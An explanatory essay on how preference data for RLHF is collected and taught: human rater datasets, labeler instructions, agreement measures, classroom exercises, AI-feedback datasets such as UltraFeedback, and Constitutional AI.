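| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 US contractors | 10,681 pairs, with at least three raters for each reply | Released later by other researchers | Group description | Released |
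| HelpSteer3 | More than 6,400 contractors in 77 countries or regions | 40,476 pairs, with three to five raters each | Up to three per pair, after filtering | Country shares for each subset | Released |
| MultiPref | 189 crowdworkers | About 10,000 pairs, with four raters each | Released later by other researchers | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| PRISM | 1,500 crowdworkers born in 75 countries | 68,371 scored replies | Released | A profile of each rater | Task wording released, with no rules on what makes a reply good |
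| Community Alignment | People in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 233,319 comparisons | Released | Samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity; individual profiles unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

HelpSteer2 and MultiPref were originally released with only a combined label for each item. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted to study why raters disagree, so they released the individual votes in *Diverging Preferences*. For HelpSteer2, they included pairs that NVIDIA had removed because the raters disagreed too much. A lecturer can therefore teach agreement using real votes without hiring raters.

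HelpSteer3 needs more care because NVIDIA filtered the votes before publishing them. Raters scored each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). Suppose five raters give −2, −2, +1, +2 and +2. NVIDIA keeps the three votes that agree most, +1, +2 and +2, and rounds their average of 1.67 to an overall preference of +2. The original split was three to two, but the published record contains only three votes, all for the second answer. If the three closest votes span more than two points, NVIDIA drops the pair.

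After this filtering, Wang, Zeng and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where large disagreements count more heavily than small ones. They attribute the high figure partly to the filtering. A student who calculated kappa from the published votes would be measuring agreement after the dissenting votes had been removed.

The details about HelpSteer3's raters are also hard to connect to their judgments. About 57% of the raters for general prompts were in the United States. For programming, 25% were in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt. But the example records on NVIDIA's page have no rater IDs or countries, only a score and a short reason for each vote.

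PRISM uses pseudonymous IDs to link every rating to a survey of the participant's background, values and wishes for AI models. Kirk and colleagues didn't give participants a definition of a good reply because they wanted to record differences in opinion. Participants scored replies to prompts they wrote themselves, so most replies have only one score. This makes PRISM good for studying who prefers what, but unsuitable for calculating kappa.

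Community Alignment comes closer to combining the two. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of replies, and 44% of the judgments come with a written explanation. Before choosing it or MultiPref for a class on labeler instructions, a lecturer should check whether the instructions given to that dataset's labelers are available.

None of the six datasets clearly includes every vote, a profile of every rater and a full set of instructions. This partly supports the textbook's stricter statement. It doesn't justify a guide that never mentions raters, since each dataset has at least some of this information and several have a good deal.

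### What students can learn without meeting a rater

A finished dataset is enough to teach how to fit a reward model, diagnose a failed run and compare training methods. It can also show how much the data matter. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, on four human datasets and tested the results on RewardBench:

| Training data | RewardBench score |
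|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 66.1 |
| Anthropic's dataset | 73.9 |
| Open Assistant, a volunteer project | 79.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 |

A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored almost 15 points higher on RewardBench than one trained on Anthropic's dataset, with roughly a tenth as many pairs. Students could run a smaller version of this experiment using only public files, but they should choose a newer test because RewardBench has flaws.

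HelpSteer2 had more raters for each reply than the original HelpSteer, but its prompts were also different and its answers came from stronger models. It is therefore impossible to tell from the finished dataset how much of HelpSteer2's success came from the additional raters.

In HelpSteer3, overall preferences for general, scientific and programming prompts cluster around −2 and +2, so raters usually thought one answer was clearly better. For prompts in languages other than English, preferences cluster around zero. Scale AI supplied the raters for the first three groups, and another vendor, Translated, supplied those for the non-English prompts. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments, and that the non-English prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers.

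A student can plot these preferences in a few lines of code and see the pattern, but can't tell from the published file which explanation is right. That would require having both vendors' raters judge the same pairs.

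## The case for teaching data collection as a skill

At a tutorial on RLHF in July 2023, held at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main meetings, Dmitry Ustalov asked who in the audience wanted to do RLHF, and everyone raised their hands. Ustalov then asked who wanted to annotate the data, and only five or ten hands stayed up. Hundreds of people were in the room, according to Ustalov's account, *When the Math Ain't Enough* (2023).

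Ustalov, who made the appeal for more interest in annotation, had studied crowdsourcing since 2012. He also had a commercial stake, because he was then working for Toloka, a company that sells data labeling. Lambert taught the other half of the tutorial. Their slides allot about 45 minutes each to the algorithms and the data, a much more even split than in Lambert's later textbook.

The argument for teaching data collection is that a reward model learns to predict whatever its raters chose, including choices they made carelessly or because they misread the task. The Brandeis lecture *Supervision Engineering* describes annotation as "the interface between human values and model behavior". On this view, students should practice writing instructions for raters as well as learn to derive the Bradley–Terry loss.

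Ustalov advises developers to prefer small, carefully made datasets to large, uncontrolled ones. HelpSteer2's strong results with relatively few pairs fit that advice. But careful collection still requires volume, and Ustalov estimates that human preferences take more than 100,000 labels.

### Six parts of a labeling project

Ustalov divides a labeling project into six parts, with many examples from photographs, where mistakes are easy to see.

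- Decomposition means splitting a hard task into easier ones. If the task is to mark every koala in a photo, one annotator marks them and another checks the result. For written answers, one annotator writes and several others vote on whether the answer is good.
- Instructions should cover the goal, the interface, the steps to follow, examples of good and bad answers, rare cases and reference material.
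- The task interface should be simple, with no more work on a page than an annotator can finish in a few minutes. The designer should try it before anyone else does.
- Quality control begins with selecting annotators. During the work, it relies on golden tasks, which are items whose correct answer the developer already knows.
- Reliability comes from giving the same item to several people and combining their labels. Ustalov recommends a majority vote for small datasets. For more than about 1,000 responses, the recommendation is the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates how often each annotator makes mistakes and weights the votes accordingly.
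- Speed and cost depend on each other. Faster delivery and rarer skills both cost more. Developers pay by the page, so the time a page takes determines the hourly wage.

Ustalov considers decomposition and instructions the most important, because doing them well makes the rest easier. Rare cases cause most of the trouble with instructions. Annotators asked "Is this cat white?" may not know how to answer if the image shows a cat that is only arguably white, several cats, or an animal that isn't a cat, or if it fails to load. The remedy is to define a white cat in the instructions and add a text box for reporting problems.

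Comparing two chatbot replies hardly needs to be broken into smaller tasks, since the rater makes a single choice. Quality control is harder, because a golden task needs a right answer and preferences are subjective. Ustalov suggests using pairs with a predictable winner, such as a reply from the current model and one from a weaker model or an earlier version. A rater who keeps choosing the weaker model's replies probably isn't reading both.

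These tests catch inattention but don't help much with close calls. The Dawid–Skene method assumes that every item has one true label. If most raters like warm replies, someone who consistently prefers blunt ones will look error-prone, and the method will give their votes less weight.

### OpenAI's instructions to its raters

The best-known labeler instructions are those for InstructGPT, and Ouyang and colleagues print a long excerpt in their paper's appendix. OpenAI asked labelers to judge whether each output was helpful, truthful and harmless, and defined all three terms.

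A helpful output follows the user's intention. It uses clear language, answers the question the user meant to ask, doesn't ramble, and asks for clarification if the request is too confusing. It also allows for users in other countries, so "football" shouldn't automatically mean American football.

A truthful output is accurate and doesn't mislead. A summary, for example, must not add details missing from the original. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should correct the false premise rather than reply vaguely that the reasons aren't totally clear.

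A harmless output does no physical, psychological or social harm to people, and no damage to property, the environment or important institutions. Raters were to mark down threats, unkindness, bad real-world advice, and sexual or violent content that the user hadn't requested.

When these aims conflicted, raters usually had to put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness. They could make an exception only if one output was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes subject such as medical advice, legal advice, therapy or loan applications.

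In an invented example of the exception, a tourist asks for a plan for a day in Lisbon. One reply offers a full itinerary but gets a museum's closing time wrong by ten minutes. The other is accurate but only names two neighbourhoods. All three conditions hold, so the rater should prefer the itinerary. If the same user asks how to take a medicine, and the fuller reply gets the interval between doses slightly wrong, the rater should prefer the short, accurate reply because the subject is high-stakes.

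When a pair remained unclear even under these rules, OpenAI asked raters which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them, so the judgment again depended on the rater's own taste.

The excerpt comes from the instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations, whereas the training instructions put helpfulness first. Lambert's slide on the document leaves out this difference, so a student could easily assume that the published priorities produced the training labels.

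OpenAI also revised its instructions during the project. It first asked raters whether an output was potentially harmful. Ouyang and colleagues dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. A class on writing instructions could use this as an example of a good revision, because raters can answer the new questions by reading the output instead of guessing how it will be used.

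Raters can disagree often even when they find their instructions clear. All 19 raters who responded to a voluntary survey said the instructions made it clear what they were supposed to do, yet the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

Hugging Face's rules, in *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023), are much simpler. They are only a few paragraphs long and draw partly on OpenAI's. They define "helpful" as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". Raters can research an unfamiliar topic briefly or skip it, and must watch for replies that break off mid-sentence or promise to do a task without doing it. The rules don't mention truthfulness or harm.

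Under Hugging Face's rules, a rater could therefore choose a dangerous answer they found useful, but under OpenAI's evaluation rules they would usually have to reject it. Neither document settles whether the warm or the blunt reply to the panicking presenter is better. Students who compare the two documents can see which preferences the employer imposed and which it left to the raters.

### How OpenAI screened its raters

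OpenAI gave candidates four tests before choosing its team of about 40 contractors.

| Test | How OpenAI judged the candidate |
|---|---|
| Flagging sensitive text, such as toxic, sexual or political content | Agreement with the researchers' own labels |
| Ranking several outputs by overall quality | Agreement with the researchers' own rankings |
| Writing replies to sensitive prompts that call for nuance | Researchers' scores from 1 to 7 |
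| Naming the topics and cultural groups for which they could identify sensitive speech | The candidate's own assessment |

The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement on flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 for the written replies. They treated these as soft limits and made the final choice subjectively. They wanted a team that could recognise sensitive content across many groups. They could not legally hire contractors based on demographics, so they relied on candidates' own accounts of what they could recognise.

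Half of the tests rewarded agreement with OpenAI's researchers. That makes sense if the aim is to find people who will apply the researchers' standards, but it also means the researchers' preferences began to shape the data before anyone compared a pair of responses for training.

Screening didn't obviously produce a more consistent team. Ouyang and colleagues also hired raters from the same vendors without screening them, and these raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, almost five percentage points more than the screened team. This isn't a clean test of screening, because the unscreened raters produced none of the training data and the researchers selected the main team for sensitivity to harmful content, which may have given its members more to disagree about. Still, a developer who looked only at agreement would have picked the unscreened raters, the wrong team by OpenAI's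 standards.

### How the form changes the data

Raters with the same opinions can produce different datasets if they fill in different forms. Lambert writes that the biggest choice is between ratings, which score each answer separately, and rankings, which put answers in order.

Ratings are hard to compare because people use scales differently. Suppose a strict rater gives a good answer 3 out of 5, and a generous rater gives a worse answer to the same prompt 4. If the developer turns these scores into a comparison, the worse answer is labelled "chosen". Some researchers in machine translation adjust for each rater's habits afterwards, but Ustalov doesn't consider this the most reliable way to get good rankings.

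A comparison avoids the problem because one person sees both outputs. When there are more than two outputs, the developer must either select which pairs to show or ask the rater to rank the whole set. OpenAI's raters scored each output from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranked all the outputs. OpenAI used only the rankings to train the reward model.

#### Ties and the length of the scale

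Hugging Face used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, so a rater who thought two replies were equally good had to choose 4, a slight preference for the first, or 5, a slight preference for the second. If the developer later keeps only the winner, as most do, a 4 counts as much as a 1, the rating for a first reply that is much better.

OpenAI encouraged raters to mark ties between outputs of similar quality, then dropped the ties before training, so the reward model learned nothing from pairs that a rater considered equal. If raters had been forced to choose, it would have learned from whichever output the rater happened to pick.

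The rule on ties also changes how far raters seem to agree. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs, of which 30 are toss-ups, and they agree on 63 of the other 70. If the form allows ties and both raters mark every toss-up as one, they agree on 63 + 30 = 93 pairs. If the form forces a choice and they pick at random on the toss-ups, they agree on 63 + 15 = 78 on average, which lowers the agreement rate by 15 points with the same raters and answers. Anyone comparing agreement between two datasets should first check whether each form allowed ties.

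#### Who judges, and what they believe

The drawback of using a separate rater to avoid flattery is that the rater has to guess what the prompt meant. Most of OpenAI's prompts came from customers, so its raters had to infer what the customers wanted. They skipped prompts where the task was very unclear and marked about 8% of the prompts in the reward model's training set as ambiguous. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater's reading of a prompt could differ from what the user intended.

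When a rater judges every turn of a long conversation, the conversation normally continues from the reply the rater chose. A rater who likes warm replies will steer the conversation differently from one who likes blunt replies, so their later comparisons will involve different prompts as well as different tastes.

Raters' beliefs about the system also affect their preferences. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road away from it. A rater who assumes that the car drives perfectly will prefer the short road. If the trained car drives less well than the rater assumed, learning from that preference could send it over the edge.

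Their model keeps the Bradley–Terry form, but an option's score depends on what the rater expects the system to do next. In a simplified version, a safe move earns nothing, while a risky one puts the system in a position to win or lose. The risky move is better only if the system then wins more than half the time. A rater who wrongly expects it to do so will recommend the risky move, even if they share the developer's goals.

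In a study with human participants, Dandekar and colleagues found that simple prompting about the system's abilities produced a statistically significant change in preferences. Their theory concerns sequences of actions, so it applies more directly to robots and AI agents than to single chatbot replies. For those uses, the instructions for raters should include information about the system's abilities.

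### Six weeks with a vendor

Lambert's example of a six-week vendor contract with weekly deliveries shows why collecting data takes practice. The buyer needs working training code and evaluations before the first batch arrives. Otherwise it can't tell the vendor what to improve in time for the next batch.

Poor preparation is hard to fix halfway through because raters are booked so far ahead that a buyer can't simply postpone the work if its model isn't ready. Lambert describes inexperienced teams that have to keep paying in the last weeks for comparisons of answers from models they don't trust. Lambert thinks that even experienced buyers probably collect millions of dollars' worth of data that never reaches a final model. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, which gave it repeated chances to adjust.

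Few students will manage such a contract, and Lambert says few organisations have the people and expertise to make full use of one. A general course should therefore spend limited time on vendors. The weekly cycle is easier to teach, because a class can label a small batch, look at the results, revise the instructions and label another batch without paying anyone.

### What expertise adds

If producing good judgments is a skill, trained raters should differ from untrained ones. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared two groups of raters at the Chinese company Baichuan AI: highly educated employees who had gone through several rounds of annotation training, and people hired from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of responses on general knowledge, logic, tables, mathematics and other subjects, and could rate either response as better or the two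 as equal.

The groups gave the same judgment on 70% of the pairs and opposite judgments on 4.5%. In most of the remaining cases, then, one group saw a difference where the other saw a tie. When Yan and colleagues left out ties, agreement rose to 77%.

They then tested an AI judge, based mainly on GPT-4, on 85 examples that the company's staff had picked, focusing on cases where the two groups disagreed. The AI judge matched the trained employees on 64% of these and the outside raters on 44%. The trained employees differed from both the AI judge and the outside raters on 9%.

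Together, these figures imply that the AI judge agreed with only the trained employees on at least 20% of the examples, and with only the outside raters on at most 9%. So when it agreed with just one group, it was usually the employees.

This doesn't show that the trained raters were right. The employees and GPT-4 might have caught the same mistakes or shared a taste for a certain style of answer. Yan and colleagues compared the judgments only with one another, not with correct answers or what users wanted. The employees were also experts in annotation, which is different from expertise in a subject such as medicine.

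The main text of the paper makes the AI judge look worse than the evidence warrants. It describes a drop from 70% agreement between the human groups to 64% between the AI judge and the employees. But the 70% comes from all 209 pairs, while the 64% comes from the 85 examples chosen for being contentious. A fair comparison would use the same pairs for both.

In subjects such as mathematics and programming, laypeople can't check the answers, so the case for expertise doesn't depend on such studies. But for questions such as whether a warm reply is better than a blunt one, training mainly teaches raters to apply somebody's rule.

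### Annotation exercises in current courses

The alignment supplement to the fifth assignment in Stanford's CS336 (2025) is optional. Students measure how well Llama 3.1 performs without further training, fine-tune it on example answers, and then train it with DPO on pairwise preference data. They build much of the training process themselves, but none of the listed tasks involves judging answers.

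Stanford's CS 329X, on human-centred language models, does ask students to make preference judgements themselves. In *Learning from Human Preferences*, Yang announces a homework in which students annotate their own preferences and then personalise a language model to them. In *Preference Tuning & Alignment*, Yang describes another version of the course, where the default final project uses the whole class's preference data, and urges students to take the annotation seriously for that reason. Personalisation makes a good introduction because the rater and the intended user are the same person. Pooling everyone's data then raises the problem of raters who want different things.

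Brandeis's COSI 230B has the most detailed exercise of the three, a 15-minute activity in *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice* (Zhao, 2026). Groups of three or four students spend five minutes writing three to five criteria for a good response, three minutes rating two responses individually, and seven minutes calculating and discussing their agreement.

The prompt is to explain opportunity cost to a high school student in two or three sentences. One response is long and formal and mentions business decisions, while the other is short and uses the example of spending $15 on lunch. Both have three sentences, so a program that counted sentences would pass both. Students have to decide how much the intended reader matters, and Zhao asks afterwards whether anyone felt drawn to the first response because of its length.

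The exercise is good for starting discussion but too small to measure much. With one pair of responses and three raters, the share of rater pairs who agree can only be 100% or 33%. A class would need more response pairs and more raters to see where it tends to agree.

Zhao also demonstrates two biases with short programs. In one, the longer response wins 80% of the time in an artificial dataset, and a simple classifier learns to predict the winner from length alone. The other program gives the response listed first a quality bonus of 0.3 standard deviations. Zhao says that this makes the first response win about 62% of the time, though the code's assumptions imply a figure closer to 58%. The remedy is to randomise the order and to collect judgments of each pair in both orders.

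Students could run the length test on a real dataset before training on it. Lambert warns that raters are also swayed by formatting, flattery and how a response begins, and that developers rarely think to cover such habits in their instructions.

### An exercise for twenty students

A fuller exercise fits into one class. The lecturer prepares ten pairs of replies and randomly divides 20 students into two groups of ten. One group gets only the question of which reply is better. The other also gets a page of instructions, which tells students to put accuracy before detail and to prefer the shorter reply when both answer the question. Everyone works alone, and each reply appears on the left for half of each group.

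Using separate groups matters because, if the same students judged the pairs twice, some would remember and repeat their first answers, and others would change their minds just because they had more time to think.

All the votes below are invented for illustration.

| Main difference between the replies | Number of pairs | Votes on each pair without instructions | Votes on each pair with instructions |
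|---|---|---|---|
| One has a factual error | 4 | 8–2 for the accurate reply | 10–0 for the accurate reply |
| One is much longer | 3 | 6–4 for the longer reply | 8–2 for the shorter reply |
| One is warmer | 3 | 6–4 for the warmer reply | 6–4 for the warmer reply |

To measure agreement, students calculate how often two members of a group, picked at random, chose the same reply. If k out of n students chose one reply, the share is

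[k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)] / [n(n − 1)].

For an 8–2 vote, agreement is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9) = 58/90, or 64%. It is 47% for a 6–4 vote and 100% for a unanimous vote. Averaged over the ten pairs of replies, agreement is 54% without instructions and 73% with them. If students chose the left-hand reply half the time overall, chance agreement is 50%, so Fleiss' kappa rises from 0.08 to 0.47.

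About three quarters of the improvement comes from the pairs with a factual error, which a lecturer would miss if they only concluded that the instructions worked. When the class discusses these pairs, students who chose the inaccurate replies will probably say they missed the mistake and would now change their vote.

The rest of the improvement comes from the pairs that differ in length, where the instructions reversed the majority. If the class made a dataset from each group's majority votes, the two datasets would have opposite labels on three of the ten rows. Nobody in the first group made a mistake, and some may reasonably object to the rule. A model trained on the second dataset would learn the lecturer's preference for short replies.

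The instructions didn't cover warmth, so they didn't change those votes. A 6–4 split is weak evidence of two camps, since ten coin flips come out 6–4 or closer about two thirds of the time. Judging the same pairs again a week later would help, because students who choose the warm reply both times probably prefer it, while those who switch may have no firm preference. The class can then write a rule about tone, swap the groups' roles and try ten new pairs.

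### Teaching students to manufacture agreement

Critics can object that this kind of training teaches students to raise agreement without asking whether they should. Ustalov says the core challenge is getting annotators to understand the task the same way as the person who set it. OpenAI selected raters partly because they agreed with its researchers. A student who learned only these techniques might treat the 6–4 split over warmth as a fault in the instructions, add a rule in favour of warm replies, and report a higher kappa. Four of the ten raters would then be recording a preference they don't hold.

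The objection is strongest where there is no correct answer. If raters miss a factual error, low agreement points to a problem that better instructions can fix. But when raters differ over tone, it is open to dispute whether anyone has made an error, and agreement statistics can't settle that.

Defenders can reply that students notice the problem by practicing annotation. A student who runs the exercise has to decide what to do with the four votes for the blunt reply, which someone who loads a finished dataset never sees. In the debrief, Zhao asks whether a rubric shared by the whole class would have increased agreement, and how much it would have reduced the diversity of preferences. Zhao also recommends looking for biases that raters share, which high agreement can hide, and checking results separately for different groups of raters.

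That is a good answer to the charge that annotation training must ignore the question, if the lecturer leaves time for the debrief. It is less convincing on whose preferences to collect. Twenty students on the same course may agree because they have similar backgrounds, and better instructions won't reveal what a retired nurse or a user in another country would have chosen.

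## The case that AI feedback changes what needs teaching

A language model can judge ten pairs of replies in seconds, a task that takes twenty students a good part of a class, and it can judge all ten again if the lecturer rewrites the instructions. People who want guides to start with AI feedback argue that, as a result, a newcomer to RLHF is now more likely to write instructions for a model than for a contractor. They think a guide should therefore first teach how to choose an AI judge, what to tell it and how to check its work. Written rules and automatic checks belong in the same lessons, because they also replace work that raters used to do.

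Much of the evidence for this view comes from Lambert, who only partly accepts it. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, chapter 12 of the textbook, Lambert dates the change to GPT-4. Earlier models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were too unreliable to judge answers or supervise data production. Once models could do both, AI feedback opened RLHF experiments to people who could never have paid for human raters.

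### Cheaper, faster and easier to inspect

UltraFeedback yields about 340,000 comparisons. Human judgments of those pairs would cost $340,000 at a dollar each, while AI judgments would cost $3,400 at a cent each.

The difference in speed matters most when the rules change. A developer who rewrites a rule for contractors has to wait for the next weekly batch of labels, and the earlier batches still follow the old rule. With an AI judge, the developer can relabel the whole dataset under the new one.

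Rules for AI judges are also easier to find. UltraFeedback includes some of its judging instructions, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents on how their models should behave. But a published rule doesn't show how a model applies it.

The argument from consistency is weaker. A model doesn't get tired or bored, and Lambert describes judges of GPT-4's class as far more consistent than earlier ones. But Lambert also cites research that found AI judges inconsistent and inclined to favour their own answers. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from SteamSHP, a small model that reads two answers and names the better one. On a set of human comparisons from Anthropic, SteamSHP picked the answer humans preferred 72% of the time when that answer came first and 39% when it came second. SteamSHP is much weaker than GPT-4, but a developer has to check whether the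 order of the answers affects any judge's choices.

AI feedback has replaced human work more in some areas than in others. Lambert writes that models now produce better example answers than most human writers can supply at scale. For preference data, academic studies find that AI judgments work about as well as human ones, yet the leading labs still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, AI judges do much of the scoring, but people still have to write the tests and establish the right answers.

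The labs keep their mix of human and AI judgments secret, and Lambert says no study has worked out the best mix across a broad range of tasks. Some later studies got the best results by sending the hard cases to people and the rest to a model. This result supports teaching AI feedback early, but students would still need to know how to collect human judgments for the hard cases.

### How Cui and colleagues built UltraFeedback

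Cui and colleagues wanted a large, general preference dataset that researchers without a budget for raters could use. They began with 63,967 prompts from six public collections. The dataset card on Hugging Face gives the number from each:

| Collection | Prompts | Type of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 20,939 | Standard language-processing tasks |
| ShareGPT | 19,949 | Conversations that ChatGPT users shared |
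| Evol-Instruct | 10,000 | Instructions that an AI model rewrote to make them harder |
| UltraChat | 9,929 | Dialogues from GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| FalseQA | 2,339 | Questions with a false premise |
| TruthfulQA | 811 | Questions that invite common misconceptions |

For each prompt, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from weak open models to GPT-4. They included several sizes of the same model family so that one writing style would appear in both good and bad answers. Otherwise a reward model might learn to recognise style instead of quality. They also gave the answering model an extra instruction each time, such as to admit uncertainty or state its confidence as a percentage.

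GPT-4 then saw all four answers together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason. Honesty here means that an answer's confidence matches what the model knows. Each aspect had its own definitions of the scores. For instruction-following, a 1 meant the answer was irrelevant, a 3 meant it complied only partly, and a 5 meant it met every requirement.

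In a separate step, GPT-4 acted as a teacher and critiqued each answer without seeing the others. It also gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 10, and these scores later caused problems.

None of this produces comparisons directly. To train their own reward model, Cui and colleagues averaged the four aspect ratings and paired answers with different averages. They also kept some information about how far apart the averages were, by subtracting a margin m in the loss:

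loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^(−(d − m)))],

where d is the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. A larger difference in ratings gives a larger m, so the reward model has to separate the two answers more widely to achieve the same loss.

### Four answers about vitamin D

One of the ShareGPT prompts is a question about the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements. The instruction-following ratings below are GPT-4's, as Cui and colleagues print them. The other ratings are invented to complete the example.

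| Answering model | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.75 |
| UltraLM 13B | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Llama 2's answer has the highest average, so it becomes the "chosen" answer. In the most widely used version of the dataset, the "rejected" answer is picked at random from the other three. GPT-4's answer therefore has a one in three chance of being "rejected", although it scored 4.5. The row would look the same if Falcon's answer, which scored 3.5, had been picked instead.

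The equal weights also affect which answer wins. If the judge's ratings stayed the same but truthfulness counted three times as much as each other aspect, Llama 2 would average 27/6 = 4.5 and GPT-4 would average 28/6, or about 4.67, so GPT-4's answer would win.

In the real ratings, the judge took a mark off GPT-4's answer because it could have gone into more detail. The answer recommended a meal with some healthy fat, perhaps in the morning, in two short paragraphs. Llama 2's answer, which had a friendly greeting and a numbered list of four guidelines, got full marks. But the user had asked for the consensus in one short line, and the scale for instruction-following doesn't mention detail. Somebody in a hurry might well have preferred GPT-4's shorter answer.

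### How Zephyr made it a teaching dataset

UltraFeedback became famous through a small chatbot. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on AI-written dialogues and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. They made one pair for each prompt and picked the rejected answer at random to make the data more varied and the comparisons harder.

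Zephyr's training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors and needed no human annotation. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with extensive human feedback. The Hugging Face team, which included Lambert, published the code, the finished pairs and tutorials, so anyone with rented hardware could repeat the work. Lambert credits UltraFeedback with having "kickstarted the DPO revolution".

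Zephyr's scores are weaker evidence about people's preferences. GPT-4 supplied the training judgments and also graded the answers in MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, the two chat tests that Tunstall and colleagues used. A model that had learned GPT-4's preferences would do well on both, whether or not people shared them. Tunstall and colleagues also say they focused on helpfulness and did not consider safety.

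### Top marks for bad answers

Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling tools, found an error in the dataset when its staff sorted the chosen answers by score and read the ones at the top. Some had a very negative critique but an overall score of 10 out of 10. Argilla soon found hundreds of these, reported the bug to the dataset's makers, and later narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples.

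The error mattered because the Zephyr pairs apparently relied on those overall scores. Tunstall and colleagues write that they chose the answer with the highest mean score, but Argilla says they used the overall score from the critique. Argilla is probably right, since it examined the published pairs. According to Argilla's *Introducing Notus*, rebuilding the pairs from the average of the four aspect ratings changed the chosen answer for about 30,000 of some 63,000 prompts. If Zephyr's pairs had already used that average, the switch should have changed very little.

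Unless Argilla's early count missed a great many faulty scores, the 2,000 it found can explain only about 7% of the 30,000 changes, so most of them must come from the change of scoring rule. They don't show that half of the original labels were wrong. GPT-4 had judged the same answers twice, once together on four aspects and once separately with an overall score, and the two methods picked different winners about half the time. Many of the answers may have been so close in quality that small differences decided the result. Even so, the disagreement undercuts the claim that an AI judge gives one consistent verdict.

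Argilla trained Notus on the new pairs, in which nearly half the chosen answers had changed, but otherwise kept it the same as Zephyr. The two models scored about the same on both tests. Notus won 91.4% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, against Zephyr's 90.6%, and scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, against 7.34. Argilla presented the AlpacaEval result as a win, but the 0.8-point gap is smaller than the uncertainty of about one percentage point that Tunstall and colleagues report for Zephyr.

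A lecturer could turn this into a short exercise in which students sort a sample by score, read the critiques at the top and bottom, and count how often the winner changes under a different rule. The training code would have run just as well on the faulty scores, so a student who watched only the loss would not have noticed them.

### Whose preferences UltraFeedback contains

The data reflects GPT-4's preferences because GPT-4 made every judgment, but several groups of people and models also shaped the data before and after those judgments.

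The people and models that wrote UltraFeedback's prompts determined which subjects came up. Only ShareGPT, with 31% of the prompts, consists of people's own conversations with a chatbot. AI models wrote or rewrote another 31%, which came from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback therefore learns a good deal about textbook exercises and artificial tasks, and perhaps less about what ordinary users ask.

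GPT-4 could choose only among the replies that the answering models wrote. If all four replies to the panicking presenter were warm, no judge could pick a blunt one. The replies also reflected preferences the models had learned in their own training. Cui and colleagues observe that the Llama 2 Chat models received higher scores for honesty, and attribute this to Meta's use of RLHF. Meta's raters may therefore have indirectly influenced UltraFeedback.

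Cui and colleagues wrote the rating instructions and decided that a good answer follows instructions and is truthful, honest and helpful. Safety isn't rated separately. The dataset card lists harmlessness among the principles that could guide the answering models, but in the breakdown below that list, harmlessness has no share of any of the six collections.

*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) rescored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with three automatic scorers. Two general-purpose reward models favoured the chosen answer in 73% and 75% of the pairs. A scorer trained to recognise safe answers favoured it in 45%, significantly below the 50% expected by chance. The researchers take this as a sign that the labels reflect one reasonable trade-off between helpfulness and safety, and that others exist.

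The result is suggestive, but 45% is close to the 50% expected by chance. In many random pairs, such as two answers about vitamin D, neither answer is likely to be dangerous, so a safety scorer has little basis for choosing between them. A sample of prompts where helpfulness and safety conflict would give a clearer test. The study still shows that a high score for agreement with UltraFeedback is weak evidence of safety.

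Whoever turned the ratings into pairs made a further choice, as the Argilla episode shows. Finally, OpenAI trained the judge, GPT-4, partly on human feedback. UltraFeedback therefore depends indirectly on human raters, and outsiders know little about who they were, what instructions they followed or what they wanted.

### From many raters to the authors of a document

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, puts more of the choice into writing. Lambert calls it the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF. The method uses a written list of principles, called the constitution, in two stages.

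In the first stage, a model answers a prompt, criticises its answer in light of one principle, and revises it. It repeats this with other principles, and the developers fine-tune the model on the final answer. In the second stage, a model produces comparisons by reading a prompt, two answers labelled A and B, and one or more principles, then picking the answer that is better and fits the principles more closely. In the early version, developers ended the text with "The answer is:" and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to A or to B. Now the model usually writes out its reasoning before choosing. Once the comparisons are made, RLHF continues as normal.

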